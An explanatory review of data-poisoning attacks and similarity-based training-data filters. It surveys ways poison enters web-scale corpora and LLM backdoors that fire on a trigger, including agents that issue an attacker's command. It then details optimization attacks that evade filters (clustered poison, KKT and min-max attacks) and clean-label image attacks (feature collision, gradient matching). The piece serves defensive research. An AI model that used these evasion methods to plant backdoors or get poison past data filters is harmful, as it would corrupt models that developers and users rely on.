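# Do similarity-based data filters survive attackers who optimize against them?

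## What is a similarity-based data filter, and what is it meant to stop?

A similarity-based data filter scores each example in a training set by its resemblance to a reference, then drops low-scoring examples or gives them less weight. Developers of machine-learning models use these filters to improve data quality. Security researchers have also proposed them as a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker changes or adds training examples to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Nonsensical poisoned examples are easy to filter out, but filtering is more difficult when the attacker knows which examples score well and writes poisoned ones to match.

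### How poison gets in, and what it is for

Much training data comes from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between leaving corrupted data on the web for a crawler to collect and sending it directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to corrupt data collected from the web. Some large datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from that domain. Datasets built from Wikipedia rely on snapshots that are taken article by article in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied.

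Attackers can also get text into pretraining data through comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds stage by stage. They found comments on 3.4% of sampled pages from Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies most pretraining text. Of the comments they inserted in simulation, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the cleaning and quality filters of a recent open corpus. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of documents, on the generous assumption that an attacker can post on every page with comments. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the same corpus.

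Such small shares matter because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs barely changes as models and datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Based on that study, Graf and colleagues assume an attack needs 250 documents. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 included, which automated commenting makes feasible.

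Attackers poison training data for different reasons. Some want to lower the model's overall accuracy. For instance, an attacker can teach a spam filter to reject legitimate mail by adding words from ordinary email to messages labelled as spam. Others want one wrong prediction, with everything else left intact so that nobody notices. Others want a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. NIST, the US standards institute, called these availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning in its 2023 taxonomy, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues revised in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

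A recent attack shows why ordinary testing is a poor safeguard against backdoors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text that was 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, their largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. It never issued the command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, and its general ability matched an unpoisoned model's.

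Attacks on language models do not always fit the three goals. An attacker may want to weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests or bias its opinions, and neither is quite a loss of accuracy or a single wrong answer.

### Poison with a correct label

The crudest poisoned examples have false labels, such as a picture of a dog labeled "fish", and someone who checks the data carefully can catch them. Clean-label poison has a correct label or answer, so checking the label doesn't expose it.

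Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave the standard image example in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker picks a photograph of a fish that the model should later misclassify, then slightly alters the pixels of a dog photograph. A person still sees the same dog, but the network's internal representation of it moves close to that of the fish. (These representations are vectors in the model's feature space, where greater distance means less similarity.) The altered photograph enters the training set under its true label, "dog". Training shifts the boundary between the classes so that the model classifies this photograph as a dog, and the nearby fish ends up on the dog side too. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target, a single altered photograph caused the target to be misclassified every time, while accuracy on other images fell by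 0.2 percentage points on average. The perfect success rate was partly due to an easy setting, in which the researchers retrained only the network's last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training images. When they retrained the whole network, they needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

In *Phantom Transfer*, a study of text data, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one language model write short answers to general-purpose questions under an instruction to favour a chosen entity, such as the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that mentioned the entity or that a second model judged to show any warmth towards it. The remaining answers looked concise and harmless. Other models trained on them still came to favour the entity, while models trained on clean answers did not. In the main experiments, the training set consisted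 entirely of such answers, so this attacker is stronger than one who can add only a few.

Having people inspect each example does not help much. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) paid 48 professional annotators to look for poison among small images. The annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons that altered the image but not its label, while random guessing would have missed about 90%.

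### What the filter computes

The filter gives each example x a score s(x; R), which is higher the more closely x resembles a reference R. It keeps x if s(x; R) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold, and drops it otherwise. A softer version keeps every example but gives those with higher scores more weight in training. The threshold can be a fixed cut-off or a quota, such as "drop the lowest 5% of each class". A quota removes data even when none of it is poisoned.

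Filters differ mostly in what they compare. The simplest filters measure the distance between an example's feature vector f(x) and the average feature vector μ of its class. The reference R is μ, and the score is s(x; R) = −‖f(x) − μ‖, so an example far from the centre of its class scores low.

A nearest-neighbour filter compares an example x with individual reference examples rather than with their average. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) includes a version that scores x by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted vote among reference examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. Each reference example's weight grows with its similarity to x, and the filter drops x when the poisoned examples have at least half the total weight. This lets the filter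 count similarity to known poison against x, which it could not do with only clean reference data.

Other filters compare examples by their effect on training rather than by what they look like. An example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. A natural score is the cosine between that gradient and the average gradient of the reference, which is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduces EPIC, a filter that groups training examples by gradient and drops the isolated ones.

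For web text the usual comparison is one of odds. Developers train a small quality classifier to tell a curated collection from the raw web and keep the fraction of web documents that it rates most likely to be curated. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score of an ideal classifier as

s(x; R) = p_R(x) / (p_R(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_R(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of the document under the reference and under the raw web. A document can therefore score well in two ways: by being typical of the reference, or by being untypical of the web. Importance sampling, a related method, resamples web text to match the distribution of the reference. The difference shows up in practice. With some references, Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering left a model worse at predicting the reference text than a model trained on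 the unfiltered web. "Similarity" is a loose word for what these classifiers measure, and an attacker has to satisfy the score, whatever its name.

### Where the reference comes from

A trusted reference is a set of examples the defender believes the attacker has not touched. A self-fitted reference is one the defender computes from the same possibly poisoned data being filtered, such as a class average over the whole training set. The formula for s(x; R) can be the same in both cases, but the attacker can influence a self-fitted R through the poisoned examples.

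Suppose a class has 100 clean points and the attacker adds 30, all at the same spot away from the true centre. The average moves 30/130, or 23%, of the way towards the poison. The poison then looks less like an outlier, while clean points on the far side look more like outliers. Adding only three points would move the average 3% of the way.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the effect on a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens, adding poison equal to 30% of the clean data. When the filter used the true class centres, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, and they derived an approximate upper limit of 7% for any attack. When the filter used centres computed from the mixed data, their attack drove the error to 40%, though with no more than 5% poison this filter still worked on this dataset. In practice nobody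 knows the true centres, and a trusted reference is the nearest available substitute.

Real filters can be hard to classify. EPIC is self-fitted, since it judges training examples against one another. SAGE's verified examples come from the poisoned training set itself and are trusted only because someone has inspected them. A quality classifier may use a carefully curated collection as one reference set, but its other reference set is the raw web, where anyone can post.

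### The hypothesis behind filtering

According to Koh and colleagues, a defender would expect these filters to work because poison that resembles clean data should not be able to change the model much. An effective attacker would therefore have to add points that look different, which the filter can find. Yang and colleagues likewise say that common filters assume poison lies far from clean data, in the raw input or in feature space.

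That is a testable hypothesis: no set of poison of a given size does much harm if every member scores above τ. It has to hold separately for each similarity score. The altered dog photograph is nearly identical to a clean one in its pixels, so a filter that compares pixels would pass it, and the hypothesis fails for that filter. In feature space, the same photograph is among the fish and far from the other dogs, so a filter that compares features might catch it. Koh and colleagues later searched for poison that scores well but still does harm.

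### How to tell whether a filter worked

The attack success rate is the share of trials or test inputs on which the attacker gets the behaviour it wanted. The definition of a trial varies, so the rates are not always comparable. For attacks on one chosen image, Han and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting, so each success adds five percentage points to the rate. For backdoors, they measured the rate on over 9,000 test images containing the trigger. Hu and colleagues gave the attacker 32 attempts at each prompt.

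The retention rate is the share of poisoned examples that remain after filtering. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to data selection for language models. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples the filter catches, or one minus the retention rate. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples the filter removes, but some papers use the term for the share of removed examples that were clean, which can give a very different number. In one setting, SAGE removed about 897 of 50,000 images, about 480 of them poisons. Its false positive rate is 0.8% by the first definition and 46% by the second.

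The accuracy of the model trained on the filtered data belongs beside all of these, because a filter that deletes everything stops every attack.

Even together, these numbers can make a filter look better than it is unless it is compared with random removal of the same amount of data. Removing a random 40% of a dataset removes, on average, 40% of the poison, so a filter does better than chance only if its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate.

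In the same setting, Han and colleagues hid 500 poisons among the 50,000 images. EPIC removed 20,174 images on average, including about 60 of the poisons. This was considerably worse than chance, since removing that many images at random would have caught about 202.

Yet the attack success rate under EPIC fell from 95% to 5%. Perhaps EPIC happened to remove the poisons that mattered most, or perhaps this attack works less well on a model trained on 40% less data. Training on a random 60% of the images would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison did not include that run. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 95% to 88%.

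Draganov and colleagues included random removal as a control. A judge model given no description of the attack flagged about 1% or less of the poisoned answers but 7.8% of the clean ones. After filtering by a stronger judge that was given a full description, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers, compared with 50% after random removal of a tenth of the data. For two of the other three entities, the judge did somewhat better than random removal, cutting the rate from 80% to 64% and from 33% to 22%.

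Poisoned images can also look more normal than clean ones. Zeng and colleagues tested a filter that uses a model trained on the poisoned set to reconstruct a typical image of each class, then keeps the images closest to that reconstruction. Against one clean-label backdoor, all 100 images the filter chose from the attacked class were poisoned, while a random choice would have included about 90 clean ones.

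The proportion of harmful examples can rise even as the retention rate falls. Li and colleagues found that quality selection could have this effect because it discarded harmless data faster than harmful data.

### What the attacker may know

An adaptive attacker is one who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. The attacker's strength depends on exactly what they know.

An attacker may know only the rule, such as that the filter compares feature vectors by cosine and drops whatever falls below a cut-off. It can then train its own scoring model, craft poison that passes it, and hope that the poison also passes the real one. If the attacker has the weights of the defender's scoring model, it can calculate how each small change to an example moves it in the defender's feature space. Many scoring models are public, and Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run released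 filtering tools while drafting poison. An attacker who also has the reference examples can compute s(x; R) exactly and keep editing until the score clears the cut-off.

Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker knows both the defender's algorithm and the clean training data. They follow the cryptographic principle that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret, and add that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details. Han and colleagues assume the attacker knows less. They argue that an attacker needs the scoring model's weights to compute the similarities directly. Even with the weights, they argue, the attacker cannot know which examples the defender will verify, because verification happens after the poisoning. They did not test adaptive attacks on SAGE and do not claim that it withstands an attacker who knows the reference set.

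Their second argument is better. The cryptographic principle forbids a secret design but allows a secret key. A reference that the defender draws at random after the poison is in place works somewhat like a key, but a well-known public corpus does not, because the attacker can download it too.

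## How does an attacker optimize against a filter it knows?

Around 2018, researchers often tested filters against attacks that weren't designed to evade filtering. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) proposed a filter of the kind then in use. The defender checks part of the data by hand and uses it as a trusted reference. In one version, the filter measures the distance from each new example to the fifth-nearest trusted example of the same class. It drops the new example if this distance is greater than it is for 99% of the trusted examples.

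One experiment tested similarity-based filters on a linear classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens. The attacker could give the poisoned points any valid pixel values and searched for the most damaging ones. With 20% poison, the error rose from 3.7% to 39.1% without a filter, but only to about 7% with one.

The poison was easy to find because the attacker had no reason to avoid extremes. A linear model's loss on a point can grow without limit as the point moves farther out, so the search pushed the poison towards the edge of the allowed range. Milder poison was harder to catch. When the attacker flipped the labels of randomly chosen emails in a spam dataset, filtering lowered the error from 18.0% to 14.9%, still well above the 11% of a clean model. Paudice and colleagues concluded that attackers face a trade-off between damage and detectability, and that realistic tests should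 include attackers who weigh the two. Their trusted set and clean training set each contained 800 digits, so the defender could have trained on the trusted digits alone.

### The attacker's problem

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the filter. Their attacker also knows the training procedure, the clean training data D_c and the test data D_test. It adds a set of poisoned points D_p, whose size is a fraction ε of the clean data. The defender fits the filter to the mixture, drops whatever scores badly and trains on the rest. After some simplification, the attacker has to solve this problem:

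maximize L(θ̂; D_test) over all choices of D_p,

subject to |D_p| = ε|D_c| and every point in D_p passing the filter,

where θ̂ = the parameters that minimize the training loss on D_c ∪ D_p.

Here L is the average loss, a smooth stand-in for the number of errors. The problem is hard because it contains a second optimization problem. To judge any candidate poison, the attacker must work out which model the defender would train on it.

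Two of the simplifications matter later. First, the attacker assumes that the filter drops no clean data, and so ignores the possibility that poison might also make the filter discard useful clean examples. Second, the attacker computes the filter's reference from the clean data alone, ignoring any shift the poison would cause. In the experiments, the defender still fits the filter to the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

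Most of the experiments use a linear support vector machine with parameter vector θ, which predicts the label y = +1 or −1 from the sign of θᵀx. Its loss on an example is max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), which is zero once the model classifies the example correctly by a margin of at least 1. A regularization term, (λ/2)‖θ‖², keeps the parameters small.

### The five filters

Koh and colleagues chose five filters to span the common approaches. Each filter gives every example an anomaly score and drops the highest-scoring 5% of each class. In the formulas, μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes, and μ_y is the average of the example's own class.

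| Filter | Anomaly score of example (x, y) | What it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | ‖x − μ_y‖ | Distance from the centre in any direction |
| Slab | \|(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(x − μ_y)\| | Distance along the line that joins the two centres |
| Training loss | loss on (x, y) of a model trained on all the data, unfiltered | Examples that the model fits badly |
| Singular-value decomposition | ‖(I − VVᵀ)x‖ | The part of x outside the data's main directions, the columns of V |
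| Nearest neighbours | distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour | Isolation |

A filter based on distance to the centre treats all features alike, although many of them do little to tell the classes apart. The slab filter addresses this by measuring distance only along the direction in which the classes differ. The training-loss filter works similarly for a linear model, except that training determines the direction.

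All five references are fitted to the same data they are used to filter, including the poison, but some are easier to change with a little poison than others. A class centre barely moves at 3% poison, but the nearest-neighbour filter compares each example with only a few nearby points, so adding a few more can change whether it removes that example. Koh and colleagues therefore used two methods of evasion.

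### Clustering the poison

The first method is to put many poisoned points in almost the same place. If six or more coincide, each has five neighbours at distance zero, and the nearest-neighbour filter rates them as the most normal points in the dataset, even if they are far from everything else.

Clustering the poison also helps the attacker against two of the other filters. Fitting one odd example reduces a model's total loss only slightly, but if a hundred examples are so similar that fitting one fits them all, the total loss falls more, and the poison ends up with a low training loss. A tight group is also more likely than scattered points to pull one of the data's main directions towards itself, which lowers its score under the singular-value filter.

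Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poison need not weaken the attack on this type of model, even though the attacker can no longer spread its points over the most damaging locations. The argument is simplest for the support vector machine. A positive example that the model has not yet fitted with enough margin pushes the parameters in the direction of its feature vector x, and a negative one pushes them in the direction −x. When training ends, all the pushes, including that of the regularization term, sum to zero. The final model therefore depends on the positive poison only through the sum of its vectors. If the attacker replaces those points with the same number of copies of their average, the sum and therefore the model stay the same.

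The average must still pass the filter, which it does if the region that passes is convex, meaning that the average of any points in the region is also in it. Each class's region is convex for every filter except nearest neighbours, which the copies pass anyway. The same reasoning applies to the negative poison. If the attacker can produce a model with some number of poisoned points, it can therefore produce the same model with no more than that number, placed at two distinct locations, one per class. The result also covers logistic regression. Attacking a support vector machine with k classes takes at most k(k − 1) distinct points.

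The proof assumes that the passing region stays fixed. In practice, concentrating the poison at two locations shifts the region, usually in the attacker's favour. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy and still keep the copies close together.

### Writing the filter into the optimization

Clustering does not help against the centre-distance and slab filters, because their references hardly move. Instead, the attacker computes the region of points that these filters accept and searches only there for the most damaging poison. For instance, if an adjustment takes a poisoned point outside this region, the attacker moves it to the nearest location that passes.

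In text data, the features are word counts, which must be whole numbers. The attacker solves the problem with fractional counts, then rounds each one up or down at random so that the expected count stays the same. Rounding tends to push points away from the class centre, and some would then fail the filter. Koh and colleagues handled this by limiting the expected squared distance after rounding instead of the distance before it. Without this correction, their attack on spam data lost a few percentage points.

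The training-loss filter is harder to write as a constraint because the points it accepts depend on the trained model, which the attack is meant to change. If the attacker uses only poison that has a low loss under the current model, the poison cannot change that model much.

### Three ways to search

The influence attack climbs the test loss directly. It starts with one positive and one negative poisoned point and estimates how a small shift in each would change the trained parameters, and how that change would affect the test loss. The estimate for a poisoned point x̃ is

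∂L/∂x̃ = −gᵀ H⁻¹ (∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x̃),

where g is the gradient of the test loss, ℓ is the loss on the poisoned point and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The attacker moves each point in the direction that raises the test loss, returns it to the passing region if necessary and repeats. The calculation with H⁻¹ is slow when there are many features, and the search can get stuck at a poor solution. The attack also has no explicit way to handle the training-loss filter and relies on clustering to pass it.

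The KKT attack avoids the two-level problem by choosing the final model first. The attacker looks for "decoy" parameters that do badly on the test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well, since a small amount of poison could not otherwise hold the model there. To find candidates, it adds test examples with flipped labels to the clean data and trains on the result. It then needs poison that makes the defender's training stop at the decoy. For the support vector machine, the condition is

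ε₊x₊ − ε₋x₋ = g_c + λθ_decoy,

where x₊ and x₋ are the two poisoned locations and ε₊ and ε₋ are the amounts of poison at each. The left side is the push from the poison. The right side is the opposing pull from clean data and regularization, with g_c the average gradient of the clean loss at the decoy. (The name comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the general form of this balance.) For fixed amounts of poison, finding the two locations that come closest to balance is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly. On the spam data, the attacker tried 48 decoys with seven ways of dividing the poison between the classes, and kept the best result.

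A decoy also solves the problem with the training-loss filter. If the attack works, the defender's model will be close to the decoy, so the attacker can require the poison to have low loss under the decoy.

The min-max attack builds on one by Steinhardt and colleagues, which replaces the test loss with the training loss on the mixed data, so the attacker maximizes the same quantity that the defender minimizes. Among the points that pass the filter, the attacker repeatedly adds the one with the highest loss under the current model, then updates the model. The original attack tends to choose points that no good model can fit, so they have little effect on the defender's model and the training-loss filter removes them. Koh and colleagues added the requirement that each point have a low loss under a decoy. The attacker then chooses points with a high loss under the current model and a low loss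 under the decoy, which pull the trained model towards the decoy.

### Results on spam and film reviews

The main tests used Enron, a set of 4,137 training emails labelled spam or legitimate, and IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the data, about 124 emails or 750 reviews. The attacker prepared one set of poison to get past all five filters, because the defender's choice of filter might be unknown. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and scored the attack by the lowest of the five resulting errors. Each filter dropped 5% of the data, so a filter that ranked the poison as most anomalous could have removed most or all of it.

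The best attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The three attacks compare as follows on Enron:

| Attack | Test error | Time to reach 17% error | Test error if the attacker has not seen the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | – | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 19.0% |

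The influence attack was too slow to run on IMDB, where the KKT attack raised the error to 27.8%. On the full set of ten handwritten digits, the min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to at least 13.7% against the two filters tested.

Older attacks did much worse. An earlier influence attack that did not cluster its points reached no more than 11% error on Enron when the defender used the training-loss or singular-value filter. The min-max attack without decoys reached 10.0% against the training-loss filter. An attack that could only flip labels raised the error by 2 percentage points, even though it faced only the centre-distance filter.

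An error of 10% or 11% is still more than three times the clean rate, although Koh and colleagues describe existing attacks as defeated by the filters. By a common measure, used for example in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an attack is effective if it raises the error by more than the share of poison. Only the label-flipping attack failed by that measure. The older influence attack was also designed to account for the centre-distance and slab filters, and it lost most of its strength to filters it was not designed for. A defender may therefore gain something from a filter the attacker did not plan for, at least until the attacker adapts to it.

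### How much the attack depends on the attacker's knowledge

The attacker in these experiments has unusually good information. The last column of the table gives results for an attacker who sees only the training data, and that attacker still does substantial damage. The influence attack loses the most effectiveness because it fits its poison closely to the test examples.

An attacker's mistakes about the training procedure matter mainly when the defender filters by training loss. Koh and colleagues tested one defender who trained with a single pass over the data and another who used the logistic loss instead of the loss the attacker expected. All three attacks remained effective against the other four filters, but the training-loss filter greatly reduced the damage. The attacker has to predict the defender's model to know which points will have a low loss, but can allow for the uncertainty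 by aiming well below the cut-off.

Stronger regularization limits the effect of any single example, but it generally made attacks on the centre-distance filter more damaging. The defender's model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data, so its errors on clean data grew.

More recent work suggests that the attacker does not need to know the filter. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict a number instead of a class. Their attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence. It optimizes a weighted combination of damage to an undefended model and low risk of detection, using a general measure of that risk instead of any one filter's score. The resulting poison got past existing defences, some of which left the model less accurate than no defence would have.

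This attacker often needs more poison, since each inconspicuous point does less damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that adding more is realistic when the data comes from many sensors of the same make, because an attacker who can compromise one can compromise others with little extra effort. They also propose a filter called BayesClean, which uses the model's uncertainty about each prediction to help decide which points to reject. It did better than earlier defences when the poison was both inconspicuous and plentiful, but the attack was designed without knowledge of any defence, so it was a weaker test of BayesClean than an attack aimed at it would be.

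The attacks by Koh and colleagues are also limited because the attacker chooses the labels as well as the features, so they are not clean-label. A person who read a poisoned email might well find its label wrong or its text bizarre. The experiments therefore concern automatic filters on datasets too large for anyone to read. The methods also assume that the defender's training finds the single best set of parameters, which holds for linear models but not for deep networks. Attackers can poison deep networks in other ways, including with the altered photographs of Shafahi and colleagues.

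### Why some datasets resist

The same attacks were far less successful on other data. At 3% poison, the influence attack raised the error from 1% to 8% on a set of dog and fish images and had almost no effect on telling ones from sevens. Steinhardt and colleagues had already proved limits on the possible harm for those two datasets, but could not do so for Enron or IMDB.

Suya and colleagues tested the three attacks and a fourth on linear models without any filter. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any given dataset, but results varied widely between datasets. With 3% poison, the error rose by less than 4 percentage points on ones and sevens, by about 9 on dogs and fish, and by more than 30 on Enron. They criticize earlier evaluations, including that of Koh and colleagues, for generating some invalid poisoned points, but they too found Enron highly vulnerable.

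In their explanation, poison does less harm when the classes are far apart, when each class varies little, and when the region where the attacker may place points is small. All three have to hold in the directions that matter to the classifier. A filter can change only the third, by shrinking that region. On ones and sevens, poison does little harm even without a filter. On Enron, the increase was about 21 percentage points with filters in Koh and colleagues' experiments and more than 30 without them in Suya and colleagues' experiments. The two implementations differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that filtering reduced the damage but did not come close to stopping it.

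### When the defender knows the true centre

Replacing the self-fitted references with trusted ones would have changed little for two of the filters, centre-distance and slab, because Koh and colleagues designed their poison to pass both filters with class centres computed from clean data. They also tried updating the centres as the poison moved, which added only a few percentage points of damage on Enron. Updating mattered more on ones and sevens with poison equal to 30% of the data, where it increased the damage from 1.1 to 7.5 percentage points.

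A trusted reference set should matter more for the nearest-neighbour filter, because copies of the poison could no longer count as each other's neighbours. Koh and colleagues left open whether a small one can defeat an attacker without making the filter reject too much good data.

Distance filters can fail even when the defender knows the centre perfectly. For example, suppose that clean examples have 10,000 features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance of an example from the centre is the sum of 10,000 squared draws, each of which averages 1, so the typical distance is √10,000 = 100. This sum varies little relative to its size, so nearly all clean examples lie in a thin shell between 98 and 102 from the centre. University of Washington's *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) concludes that any cut-off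 that keeps the clean data must grow with the square root of the number of features. In this example, a filter that drops the most distant 5% of clean examples has a cut-off of about 101.2.

If 3% of the dataset is poison, all at distance 100 from the centre in the same direction, every poisoned point passes the filter because its distance is typical. Together, the poisoned points move the average by 0.03 × 100 = 3 in that direction, which is three standard deviations of a single feature. This error is severe if the defender uses the average, for example to classify new examples by the nearest class centre. Knowing the true centre when filtering doesn't help, because the defender still computes the final average from data that includes the poison.

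Comparing individual examples does not help here either. Two clean examples typically lie about 141 apart, and so do a poisoned example and a clean one. A nearest-neighbour filter with a trusted reference would therefore rate the poison as ordinary. One with a self-fitted reference would rate it as unusually normal, because the poisoned points have each other as neighbours.

The poison is still easy to detect as a group. Along the attacker's direction, clean examples rarely fall more than 3 or 4 from the centre, while every poisoned point is at 100. This raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 300. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* explains that a defender can search for the direction with the largest variance and remove the points responsible. An attacker can avoid this check by scattering the poison in random directions, but then the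 points largely cancel out and the average hardly moves. Efficient methods of this kind, with proofs that they work, are only about a decade old, according to Bahng and Zhang (2026) in *Robust Statistics*.

Features in real data tend to move together, so examples vary mainly in a smaller number of directions, and the attacker has less room to move the average. With 100 independent features instead of 10,000, the typical distance is 10, and the same 3% of poison moves the average by only 0.3 standard deviations.

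## Can filters on learned features tell clean-label poisons from clean data?

The attacks by Koh and colleagues target linear models, whose features are fixed in advance. A deep network learns its own features, and distances between them reflect content better than distances between pixels do. Two photographs of frogs usually lie close together in feature space even if few of their pixels match. Clean-label attackers exploit the difference between pixel space and feature space, so a filter that works on learned features might catch poison that a person would miss. In published tests, such filters removed nearly all the poison that lay among images of another class in feature space, but they did much worse against poison that did not.

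### Three ways to make a correctly labelled image harmful

In each of these attacks, the attacker wants the model to misclassify a test image, the target, as a particular class. The attacker picks one or more base images from that class and alters them slightly.

Feature collision is the attack behind the altered dog photograph. Shafahi and colleagues compute the poison p from a base image b and a target t as

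p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) is the network's feature vector for image x. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space, and the second keeps it close to the base image in pixels. The constant β sets the balance. The attacker alternates between the two, taking a step that brings the features closer to the target's and then a step back towards the original pixels.

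If the defender retrains only the last layer, the features stay fixed and the boundary between the classes rotates by 23 degrees on average. If the defender retrains the whole network, the early layers adjust instead, moving a single poison back among the other images of its class but leaving the target where it was, so the attack fails. Shafahi and colleagues got around this by making about 50 poisons from different base images and blending each with a faint copy of the target. The network could not easily separate so many varied images from the target, so training moved the target into the wrong class along with them.

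Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the network that computes the features. Zhu, Huang and colleagues addressed this in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) by surrounding the target with several poisons in feature space. If a linear classifier gives all the poisons the same label, it also gives that label to every point between them. The attack stops improving once the target is inside the group, and the target often ends up near the edge, where slightly different features in a defender's network can leave it outside.

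Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, put the target at the centre. Their attacker trains several substitute networks, with feature functions φ₁ to φ_m, and chooses k poisons x₁ to x_k to minimize

Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²,

while changing no pixel by more than a set limit. No single poison has to match the target, because only their average does. The researchers tested the attack on networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, whose last layer the defender then retrained on 500 more. Five altered ship images made the model label a chosen frog as a ship in 42.5% of trials, and ten did so in 57.8%. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that the alterations were noticeable at this setting, which strains the term "clean-label". With a limit about a third as large, five poisons still succeeded in 33% of trials.

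Both attacks depend on features that stay roughly where they were when the attacker made the poison. Training from scratch breaks that assumption. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, proposed gradient matching for this case. An attacker who could choose labels would simply add the target to the training set with the wrong label. One who cannot choose labels can still craft correctly labelled images that push the model in the same direction. The attacker minimizes

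1 − cos(g_t, Σᵢ gᵢ),

where g_t is the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce and gᵢ is the gradient of the i-th poison with its correct label. The attacker computes both on a single network already trained on clean data. The match has to persist while the defender trains a different network from random starting values, and in the experiments the average alignment stayed positive throughout training.

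Geiping and colleagues compared poisoning objectives within the same framework, altering 1% of CIFAR-10 and training an 18-layer network from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials, against 3.75% for the bullseye objective and 1.25% for feature collision. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images succeeded 80% of the time. Gradient-matched poison looks like its own class in pixels and mostly lies among that class in feature space too. It resembles the mislabelled target in the direction of its gradient.

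### Checking an image's label against its neighbours

Feature collision leaves an obvious trace, such as an image labelled "dog" whose neighbours in feature space are all labelled "fish". Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built a filter that uses this trace in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training image, the filter finds the k nearest images in feature space and drops the image if its label differs from the most common label among them.

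The choice of k matters because poisons can be one another's neighbours. Suppose an attacker places n poisons around the target. Each poison has at most n − 1 others nearby, so if k exceeds 2n, poisons make up less than half of its neighbours. The rest mostly belong to the target's class and outvote them. The defender does not know n but can choose a large k. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to one to two times the number of images in a class.

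They tested the filter on CIFAR-10, using only sets of poison that had succeeded against an undefended model:

| Filter | Feature collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Convex polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance to class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

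Deep k-NN stopped every attack in both tests. Random removal also stopped a third of Zhu and colleagues' convex polytope attacks, although it left more than 90% of the poison in place. An attack that relies on five poisons is fragile, which may explain part of any filter's apparent success against it.

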